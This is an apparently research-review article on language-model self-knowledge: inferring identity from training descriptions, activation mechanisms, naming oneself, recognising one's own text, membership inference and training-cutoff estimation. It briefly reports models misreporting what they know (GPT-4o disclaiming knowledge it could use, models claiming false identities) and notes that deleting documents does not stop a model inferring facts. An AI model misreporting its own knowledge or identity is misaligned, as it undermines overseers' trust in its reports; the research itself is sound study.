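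After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and named any other chatbot less than 1% of the time. But it also called itself Pangolin in 49% of conversations with no earlier replies, so the German text added to a strong existing tendency. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of being able to identify any of the three. The models therefore succeeded in one of six combinations of model and chatbot, although they were generally better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

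In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained Axolotl's behaviour into the models over seven rounds, with a growing share of vowel-initial words. A GPT-4o model that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while one that had not learned them needed all seven. The model that had learned the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate fell after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth. The experimenters could not say whether this decline counts against the inference or whether the model was forgetting the descriptions.

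### A constant direction in the activations

Fine-tuning can change these models in a surprisingly simple way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and added a task in which the model learns to choose risky or safe options. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. If a part of the network normally turns an input x into Wx, the adapter changes the result to Wx + BAx (leaving out a scaling constant), where A and B are small trained matrices. In principle, BAx could point in a different direction for every input.

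Wang and colleagues put the adapter in a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They measured cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 for two vectors a and b that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearly all pairs had a similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding roughly c(x)v, where v is a fixed direction and only the amount c(x) depends on the input x. They then dropped the adapter and trained a single vector directly, which worked as well as the adapter or better on all three tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

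They tentatively suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as Paris, and can already answer questions about it, and that training pushes the activations for "City 50337" towards that representation. This reduces the errors on distances and also lets the model give the right country and food. In the version of the risk task that rewarded safe choices, the words most closely aligned with the direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

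Some of their results fit this explanation less well. If training moved the code name to the real concept, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the two. It usually didn't, and training again from a different random start produced a rather different vector. Adapters in every layer also did very badly on the city and function questions, so the simple solution appeared in a setup that allowed few others. The results show that one direction can be enough, but pretraining changes all the weights and might work differently.

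Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used small adapters that could add only multiples of one direction. These were enough for a model to report that it had learned to write insecure code. The directions for insecure code and risk-taking were nearly perpendicular, so the experiments did not find a general direction for self-knowledge.

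If this account is right, most of the "reasoning" about Paris happens before anyone asks a question. The training procedure finds a direction that fits thousands of distances, and when someone later asks about the food, the model answers largely as it would about Paris. Evans suggests that in some cases part of the reasoning takes place during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data. This is still inference in the sense that the conclusion depends on the evidence, since distances that pointed to Lagos would have led to a different answer. But the model need not ever consider the distances and conclude that the place is Paris. The Taylor Swift question is different because the model has to combine the two facts while computing its reply.

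Wang and colleagues did not test the chatbot descriptions, and the mechanism there is less clear. Imran and colleagues propose that the model may infer the behaviour from the replies and then retrieve the name of the chatbot that behaves that way, or that the German text may directly activate a name that training has linked closely to answering in German. Only a model that works the first way could also identify which chatbot would *not* have written the replies.

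### Why an outside model could do the same

With either mechanism, the model makes real inferences, but it draws them from text rather than from privileged access. GPT-3.5, for example, had no special access to the identity of City 50337, which is not a fact about GPT-3.5. Any capable model trained on the same distances could work it out, and GPT-4 did so more accurately.

A model can also conclude that a description applies to it without relying on internal states. GPT-4o's clue that it was Pangolin came from German replies in the conversation, which another model with the same fine-tuning could have read. An outsider might do better if it had more accurate documents. If a model trained on version 5.1 of a dataset relied on the paper about version 5.0, it would be wrong about itself wherever the versions differed, and it could not detect the mistake through this kind of inference.

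Berglund and colleagues' suggestion about text from similar models may be an exception. If a model detected that such text was unusually easy for it to predict, its evidence would be a fact about its own computation, which an outsider could not learn from the text. None of these experiments tested this.

Since the other clues are all in the training data, a developer could in principle train a second model on the same data and question it to find out what the first might infer. Deleting the documents that state a fact outright would be a weaker safeguard, because a model may still infer the fact from the remaining documents. GPT-3.5, for example, identified Paris from thousands of examples, none of which named it as the hidden city.

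## Knowing which model one is

Developers choose a model's name, and the same weights would work just as well under another one, so a model could not discover its name even by inspecting its own structure perfectly. It has to have read the name somewhere. Even a chatbot that infers its name from its own German replies must have read which chatbot answers in German. The name can come from the system prompt, post-training examples, or text written by other models, in which case it is often another model's name.

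### A name in the system prompt

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports an accidental discovery that the system prompt can strongly affect whether a model knows its own name. GPT-4o was given a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. On the public website, 98% of its choices favoured GPT. Through the programming interface, which sends requests to the model without the website's system prompt, the figure was 53%, about what random choice would give. Without that prompt, GPT-4o apparently did not know which name was its own. When asked leading questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?", both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that they were Claude 2.0. A model that firmly knew its own name would have corrected the question.

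The experimenters then added a line to the system prompt that gave the model either its real name or a rival's. This time the list contained first-person words such as "I" and "mine" and third-person words such as "they" and "them". When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o linked "GPT" with the first-person words and "Claude" with the third-person words in 99% of its choices. When told it was Claude, it did so in 0.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same comparison with Claude showed a drop from 77% to 4%, but when it was told it was ChatGPT, its choices were split roughly evenly.

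To test whether the models were only playing a part, the experimenters also instructed them to be neutral and unbiased. This barely changed their preference for the assigned name. Whether or not they were acting, the models got the name from the prompt, and an outside model could have read it there too.

### Learning to speak as an AI

A model whose prompt doesn't give its name has to rely on its training to identify itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* traces how training produces these self-descriptions. The study counted phrases in four collections of training text and followed two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 pretraining checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). It also tested OLMo 2 after each of three post-training stages. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2 was trained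 on newer web text that includes them. The phrase counts used Dolma, a public collection, as a close substitute for OLMo 2's training text.

| Phrase (occurrences per billion tokens) | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
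| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The last two columns are post-training data. The preference data consists of pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The rates differ far more than the counts. "As an AI language model" occurs roughly 700 times in Dolma and 1,700 times in the example conversations, which are about 4,000 times smaller. The phrase therefore appeared many times in OLMo 2's pretraining data, but it was spread thinly, and nothing marked it as something the model itself should say.

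The models' output shows the same difference. Pythia almost never wrote as an AI. Of 42,500 continuations from its 410-million-parameter version, 62 contained a first-person description of an AI, and all 62 were accidental. Before post-training, OLMo 2 mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations but rarely wrote as one, and 74% of those rare cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. The ratio of first-person descriptions to third-person mentions rose from about 0.06 at the end of pretraining to 1.95 after post-training. Pretraining had taught the model how chatbots talk about themselves, and the example conversations made it talk that way in its own replies.

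The habit depended heavily on format. Chat software normally surrounds each message with markers that show whose turn it is. The finished model referred to itself as an AI in 34% of its continuations with these markers and in 5% without them. Even with the markers, 24 of 25 diary entries that the model wrote "as itself" described a human day, with walks by the river and jogs through the park.

These models are small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the study counted generic phrases rather than the names of models or companies. Names probably enter in the same way, since nanochat's documentation recommends this method for giving a chatbot its identity, but the counts do not show that they do.

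### Answering with another model's name

If the training data includes few examples with the model's correct name, the model may give another name that appears in the data. In one reply to users, Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Gemini-Pro answered in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a product of the search company Baidu. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) called this "identity confusion" in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and found it in seven of the 27 models they examined.

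Li and colleagues found good evidence that the models that misidentified themselves were not just another company's model under a new name. They compared the models' outputs and found that versions of one model resembled each other, while the misidentified models were clearly distinct from the models they named. They concluded that the models were hallucinating, or making up a false answer. The comparison doesn't show where the false name came from. A model could learn to output "I am ChatGPT" from transcripts on the web, or from ChatGPT replies that a developer used as training data, without resembling ChatGPT in other respects.

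In a January 2026 count, a similar share of models (11 of 41) named the wrong developer. Results depend heavily on which models are tested and how. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right family, such as GPT or Claude, every time. The tenth, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, called itself Claude in half of its replies.

Results from Bai and colleagues do not show that written reasoning before the answer helps a model name its family. Reasoning models named the right family in nearly every trial. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were always right, and GLM-4.5 accounted for all the errors. But GPT-4.1, which answers without written reasoning, was also right every time, even though *Extreme Self-Preference* found confusion about identity in models that answer this way. A model can recall its family from training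 with or without written steps. The exact version is harder, since much of the training data predates the name. In the same study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 labeled "gpt-5" a fake, mistakenly reasoning that OpenAI had not released such a model.

Less direct questions produce many more errors. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, expected most models to answer a plain question correctly, so they hid it in other requests. One asked whom a museum label fifty years from now would credit with creating the model. Another asked which organisation a film detective would accuse of building it. Their software sent up to three follow-up questions if the model was evasive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the conversation. In August 2026 they reported results for 16 models. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82% across models.

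MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. The rate sometimes differed sharply between successive versions of a model. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest, but did not test, that developers had trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity.

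These rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a wrong name. Story-like questions encourage models to make things up, and when the experimenters checked some of the verdicts by hand, they found that the judge had not consistently separated direct claims from claims made while playing a role. The results do suggest that many models have learned their name as the answer to a particular kind of question. They may not give that answer when a question looks different, much as OLMo 2 largely stopped describing itself as an AI when the turn markers were missing.

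Most of the false answers named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Krishna and Jain see this as a possible sign of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They may be right, but these are also among the best-known AI companies, so a model that had never seen their models' outputs would probably name them too if it had to guess. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need models with known training data, some trained on another model's replies and some not.

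### Recognising one's own writing

A model might also identify itself indirectly, by recognising text it wrote. This looks more promising as a form of privileged access, because each model assigns its own probabilities to the words of a text, which an outsider with only the text cannot see.

A model should often predict its own text better than other writers' text, because each token in it was drawn from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.7 and "large" 0.3, while another writer reverses those probabilities. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. The model's average surprise for this choice is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 0.88 bits on its own text and 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 1.74 ≈ 1.37 bits on the other writer's. Over a few hundred such choices, the difference becomes easy to detect.

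A model with probabilities p has an average surprise of H(q) + D(q‖p) on text from a writer with probabilities q. H(q) measures how varied the writer's choices are, and D(q‖p) is the extra surprise caused by the mismatch between writer and model. The mismatch is zero for text the model itself generates at a temperature of 1. But H(q) can be very small for a writer who uses stock phrases, so another writer's text can be easier for the model to predict than its own.

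The calculation also assumes that the model sees the same prompt when reading as it did when writing. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four open models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, and compared the results with human summaries using perplexity, a standard measure that rises with average surprise. With the prompt (the article and instructions) included, a randomly chosen summary by the model had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human one at least 97% of the time for every model. With the summary alone, the figure fell to between 32% and 52%, where 50% is chance. It was lowest for Ministral-3-8B, which usually gave the human summaries lower perplexity, perhaps because its training data included some of them.

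An experimenter can calculate perplexity from the model's probabilities, but the model cannot look it up directly. Estimating perplexity would present the model with the same obstacle as detecting its own temperature.

Early tests of whether models recognise their own text gave conflicting results. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, reported that several models could pick out their own summaries without special training. *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, by Davidson and colleagues, found no such ability the same year, using tests designed around security risks. Bai and colleagues consider the positive evidence weak because performance was only slightly above chance.

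Part of the disagreement may come from the form of the question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, point out that models are better at choosing their own text from a pair than at answering yes or no about a single text. Choosing from a pair only requires judging which text seems more like the model's own, while the yes-or-no question also requires a baseline for how familiar the model's own writing normally seems.

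In October 2025, Bai and colleagues tested whether ten models could recognize their own writing when shown one text at a time. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion pieces. Every model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. Since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, it could score 90% by always answering no. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones.

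In a second task, the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. At least 94% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts, and no more than five of the ten models ever named themselves. Their written reasoning helps explain these choices, since models tended to treat good writing as a sign of GPT or Claude. GPT-5 attributed one Gemini text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the test.

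The models were therefore applying stereotypes about AI systems, much as an outside reader might. Choosing from a list also requires a model to know its exact name, which GPT-5 evidently did not. The yes-or-no question avoids that problem, but a model may answer "no" for reasons unrelated to recognition. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues also say that developers may have trained some commercial models to suppress self-recognition. The test shows that these models' answers did not reliably identify their own text, but it does not rule out that something inside the models could.

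### A signal that the answer does not use

Zhou and colleagues studied the activations of three open models, each with about eight billion parameters. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the last-layer activations differed between a model's own texts and those of others. Using labelled examples, the researchers found the main directions in which the activations varied for each group, then assigned a new text to the group whose directions fitted its activations better.

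For Qwen3-8B, this method was right 99.5% of the time when the other texts were by people and 94% when they were by ChatGPT, but only 74% and 66% when they were by two other open models. Much of the signal may therefore distinguish AI writing from human writing, with a smaller part specific to Qwen. Zhou and colleagues then edited the activations to make the model's answer match the method's result. The model's accuracy improved, but its answers now came from the method, which used labels that the model had never had.

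A model's last-layer activations can encode whether it wrote a text without affecting its yes-or-no answer. Let h be the list of these activations. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of h with that token's list of weights, w, and adding a constant. Its preference for "yes" over "no" depends on the difference between their scores, (w_yes − w_no)·h plus a constant. If authorship changes h only in a direction perpendicular to w_yes − w_no, this difference stays the same. For example, the activations might be (3, 1) for the model's own text and (3, −1) for everyone else's. A classifier could then identify the model's own text from the second number, but the model would give the same answer for every text if its answer depended only on the first.

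Zhou and colleagues instead propose that the model loses information when it converts activations into probabilities. This loss may contribute, but the problem can occur without it. A vocabulary usually has many more entries than h has numbers, so the full set of probabilities can preserve most of the information in h, even though the choice between two particular words may not depend on that information.

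In the June 2026 study of news summaries, Ardoin and colleagues found a similar signal with a simple classifier. They averaged the activations from one layer, usually near the middle of the network, and trained the classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. Given a random summary of each kind, it ranked the two correctly at least 98.5% of the time, even without the article, a condition in which perplexity had failed. But they never asked the models who had written the summaries, and they did not include unaltered text from other models. They note that other researchers have detected AI text from the activations of a model that did not write it. The result therefore doesn't show that a model has special access to its own authorship.

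Another experiment in the same study came closer to a mark that only certain models can detect. Ardoin and colleagues added a random pattern to a model's activations while it wrote, then gave the text to an unaltered copy. A classifier trained on the copy's activations could identify which of two patterns had been added, almost without error for the larger models. This worked within a model family, but accuracy fell to chance when a model with a different architecture had written the text. However, a separate classifier detected the mark rather than the model itself, and another copy of the model would work as well as the original.

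*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* tested whether models themselves use such a signal, in a simpler case of ownership. The experimenters placed the same text in a conversation as an assistant, user or system message, so that only the label differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of those 13 recognised the assistant's message as their own when asked who had written it. The other six had the signal but did not use it in their answers, and no model without the signal recognised the message.

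Editing the activations showed that the signal caused the answers. In six of the seven models, the experimenters replaced the part of the activations that marked a message as the assistant's with the values for a user's message. The models then almost never claimed the message as their own. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message, although the size of this effect varied widely. After either edit, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers correctly.

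This self-report depends on an internal state, but it concerns the label on a message, not writing style. Anyone who can see the labels can give the same answer. The models had not written any of the 150 test texts, so when Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77, it was claiming to have written a text that the experimenters had put in its turn.

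## Recognising training texts and dating the end of training

Labels in a conversation show which messages are the assistant's, but the texts a model learned from leave only small, unlabelled changes in its weights. Researchers interested in copyright and privacy have spent years trying to determine from outside whether a given text was in a model's training data, a task they call membership inference. Their results indicate how much evidence a model could use to answer the same question about itself. The end date of the training data is easier to estimate, and researchers have compared the dates that dozens of models give with what those models know.

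### How outsiders test for a training text

Training makes the training texts easier for the model to predict, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts a candidate text x₁, …, xₙ. The loss is its average surprise per token:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A low loss is treated as evidence that the model was trained on the text, so the score is −L(x), and the tester classifies a text as a training text if its score is above a chosen threshold.

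Loss alone favours texts that are easy for any model to predict. To correct for this, testers can compare the model's loss with that of a reference model that did not learn from the text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this comparison. With the sign reversed so that a higher score means stronger evidence, it is L_ref(x) − L(x), the reference model's loss minus the tested model's loss. Suppose the tested model has a loss of 1.2 on a nursery rhyme and 3.0 on an engineering memo, while the reference model has losses of 1.3 and 3.4. The rhyme looks more like a training text by loss alone, but it scores only 0.1 on the comparison, while the memo scores 0.4.

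Both tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only the text a model writes. They give it the opening of a document, sample several continuations ŷ₁, …, ŷ_d, and compare each with the real continuation y. One of their measures is coverage:

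Cov(ŷ, y) = (words of y inside a run of at least m words that also occurs in ŷ) / (all words of y)

The final score can be the highest coverage among the samples, on the reasoning that a model will rarely reproduce an unfamiliar document closely even once.

Researchers usually compare such tests by AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text the model was not trained on, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

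### What remains when dates and styles match

The tests look moderately good on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.64 for the loss test on Pythia-6.9B. The reference-model test scored 0.50, so using a poorly chosen reference model can give worse results than using none. Regeneration reached 0.64 on a version of GPT-3.5.

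The presumed training texts in the WikiMIA benchmark are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the others date from after 2023. A test can therefore separate the two groups by subject matter. On several benchmarks of this kind, classifiers that never used the model have outperformed the published tests.

Hallinan and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same article summaries. When Yin and colleagues ran the tests on it with Qwen2-7B, the loss test scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and the regeneration test scored 0.54. Their own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reproduce the candidate texts and then checks which ones it reproduces best, scored 0.61. The weights may therefore hold more information about training texts than a model's ordinary output reveals, but a model is not retrained this way before it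 answers a question.

Even a matched benchmark relies on a guess about what the developer used. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this guess by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose exact training order is public, and inserting documents of their own. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The developer's original model was trained on the same data without the insertions, so it served as an almost ideal reference model.

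The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one was inserted into the training data once. Training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average (0.022 nats per token). In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The effect is therefore real but small compared with the differences between documents. The loss test had an AUC of 0.52, and the best test without a reference model reached 0.57.

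A reference model helped more when it more closely resembled the model being tested. An earlier checkpoint of OLMo 2 gave an AUC of 0.60, a run on the same data in a different order gave 0.75, and the original run gave 0.77. Even with the original run, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. At that threshold, if one candidate in 500 were a training text, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

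A model may also predict a document unusually well only because it was trained on similar ones. Scientific papers from the arXiv website that Banaei and colleagues had *not* inserted became easier to predict by 0.042 nats per token, presumably because most of the inserted text came from the same site. Inserting a paper made it easier to predict by only a further 0.023 nats per token.

### Repetition and fame

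Texts repeated in training are easier to detect. In the OLMo experiment, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from one to 32. At a 1% false-alarm rate, comparison with the original run detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs.

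Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, studied repetition in ordinary pretraining data, where some sentences occur once and others thousands of times. A public index gives the exact number of times any sentence occurs in the training data of the OLMo 2 and Pythia model families. Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, and made most of the comparison sentences by replacing one word with a near-synonym and checking that the result never occurred in the OLMo data.

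| Copies in the OLMo 2 training data | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

If the test detected memory, the scores should rise from the first row to the third, but they fall slightly, within the margin of error. The result for famous lines looks much better, but it is based on only twelve lines, and famous lines differ from other sentences in more than their number of copies, because people also quote, discuss and imitate them. They are also common in both families' data, so Nik Khah could not compare a model trained on many copies of a line with one trained on few.

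That comparison was possible for 747 ordinary sentences, because the two collections contain them in very different proportions. If the number of copies matters, a sentence that is more common in the OLMo data should be relatively easier for OLMo to predict than for Pythia. Within each novel, this relationship was very weak. The rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss, where −1 would be a perfect relation, was −0.08 for models of about seven billion parameters and −0.07 for the larger pair, and the latter was not statistically significant.

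The near-synonyms also revealed a flaw in tests of this kind: a high score may not show recognition. The original sentence was easier to predict than the altered one in over 90% of pairs, but for ordinary sentences, the advantage was about as large after training on one copy as after a hundred. The original word seems to be easier to predict because it fits better, not because the model had memorised the sentence.

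Very different conditions may explain why these findings differ from the 79% detection rate after eight copies. Banaei and colleagues had a near-identical reference model, used whole papers instead of single sentences, and inserted them late in training. Late insertion matters because further training overwrites much of what a model retains. Documents inserted early in the same run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

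### Completing a passage that was not in the data

If a model recites a long passage, that seems to be much better evidence that it was trained on the passage than a small change in probability would be. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this inference by deleting passages from the training data and training again. They first trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and listed the passages where it produced the next 25 exactly. The list had about 77,000 passages for the smallest model and 176,000 for the largest, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

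The researchers then removed every exact copy of the listed passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. Every passage in a sample the researchers traced had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When they removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the new models still completed about 1% of the passages. Many of these followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

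Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They made many copies of a post that was almost certainly not in Qwen-2.5's training data, replacing about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even the smallest version of the model could complete the original post. Whether the model had "trained on" the post depends on the definition, because the copies together contained all of its text, though none contained an unbroken passage of it.

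A model can recite a text without knowing that it was training data, because reciting only requires predicting each next token. To know where the text came from, the model would also have to distinguish passages it memorised from passages that are merely predictable, and it can produce both equally fluently.

### Asking the model

Few researchers have asked a model itself whether it was trained on a given text. In the closest test in the comparison by Hallinan and colleagues, a model is shown a passage among paraphrases and has to pick out the original. On WikiMIA, this test scored 0.55 for a version of GPT-3.5. Regeneration, in which outsiders sample the model's continuations, did better on the same model, scoring 0.64.

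A model is poorly placed to judge which texts it was trained on. Even if it could look up its loss on a passage, the loss would mean little without a reference. The most informative reference in the OLMo experiment was a nearly identical model that had not been trained on the document, and a model contains no record of how it would have turned out without one text. An outsider with access to such a comparison model may therefore be better able to identify a model's training texts than the model itself.

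Models may do better with facts they learned than with particular texts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models for dated facts such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one version of the test, models only chose an answer, and in another they also had to label it as known or guessed. The researchers scored knowledge only on cases where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer, and they gave rate rises and cuts the same weight as the much more common months without a change. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

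GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Its claims were still informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not. Much of this 34-percentage-point difference came from when the facts dated from, because GPT-5 said it knew nothing from after its cutoff. Among facts from the same period, the difference was 18 percentage points.

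The remaining 18 points could come from the model monitoring its own memory or from a general rule about which facts anyone remembers. GPT-5 claimed to know 5% of share prices but got 59% right, as if it assumed that nobody memorises them. It said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a guess. An outside model could apply the same rule about share prices, but Qian and colleagues did not test whether such a model could predict GPT-5's successes as well as GPT-5 can.

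The claims also depended on the prompt. With an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, GPT-5's claims of knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%).

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

A model can have three different cutoff dates: the one its maker states, the one it gives when asked, and the one outsiders measure from its answers. The stated date does not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that makers publish it to warn users about unreliable answers. It may cover only pretraining, while post-training data adds a small amount of later information.

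In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured models' training cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They collected about 80,000 news items, had a language model draft 8,400 questions, and selected by hand those that nobody could reliably answer before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human judges.

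With the scores in order of date, an algorithm called PELT looks for changepoints, where the average shifts. In its usual form for this purpose, PELT chooses the changepoints that minimise

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of changepoints).

Without the penalty β, the best fit would put every question in its own segment. Splitting a segment into parts with n₁ and n₂ questions and averages m₁ and m₂ reduces the squared error by n₁n₂(m₁ − m₂)²/(n₁ + n₂), and PELT keeps the split if this reduction exceeds β. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.72 before September 2023 and 0.19 afterwards. With 100 questions on each side, splitting there would reduce the squared error by 50 × 0.53² ≈ 14.

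The measured date in the table is the last changepoint. Errors are in months, and a minus sign means the model's own answer was too early.

| Model | Maker's date | Self-reported | Measured | Error against measured date | Error against maker's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | July 2024 | July 2024 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Sept 2023 | +3 | 0 |
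| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 | −8 | −9 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 | −15 | −13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | −24 | −34 |

Grok-4's scores fell in two steps, in November 2024 and January 2025. Measured from the first drop, its self-reported date is off by 13 months. In one place, Pęzik and colleagues instead give that date as November 2023, which would make the error a month smaller.

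Of the 34 models in the benchmark with a measured date, 19 gave a date at least six months too early. Only two, both with eight billion parameters, gave a date that was clearly at least six months too late.

Refusals complicate the measurement. GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, so the drop in its scores could reflect training to refuse as well as a lack of knowledge. Paleka and colleagues found a possible example of such training masking what the model had learned. GPT-4o normally disclaimed knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, but when the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

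Multiple-choice questions that require an answer avoid this problem. Qian and colleagues used their financial questions to estimate cutoffs for four models, two of them newer than most models in LLMLagBench. They treated a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as its normal level and looked for the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between that level and chance. For a model that normally scored 67%, the midpoint would be 47%. The errors below count from the end of that quarter.

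| Model | Maker's date | Self-reported | Knowledge ends | Claims of knowledge end | Error of self-report, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | within the quarter |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | +7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | +30 |

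The two newer models dated the end of their training well. GPT-4o showed little sign of hidden later knowledge, at least of financial figures. But the cutoff measured with financial figures was earlier than the one measured with news questions, by about seven months for GPT-4o and more than two years for Llama.

### Why one model has several cutoffs

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions. Dozens of newspapers may report a death, but far fewer documents give the average exchange rate for a particular month. A model can therefore answer questions about the news correctly up to a much later date than questions about exchange rates.

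In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that the age of the training documents matters too. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and found the month whose versions each model predicted best, which they call the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, it was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from 2019 best.

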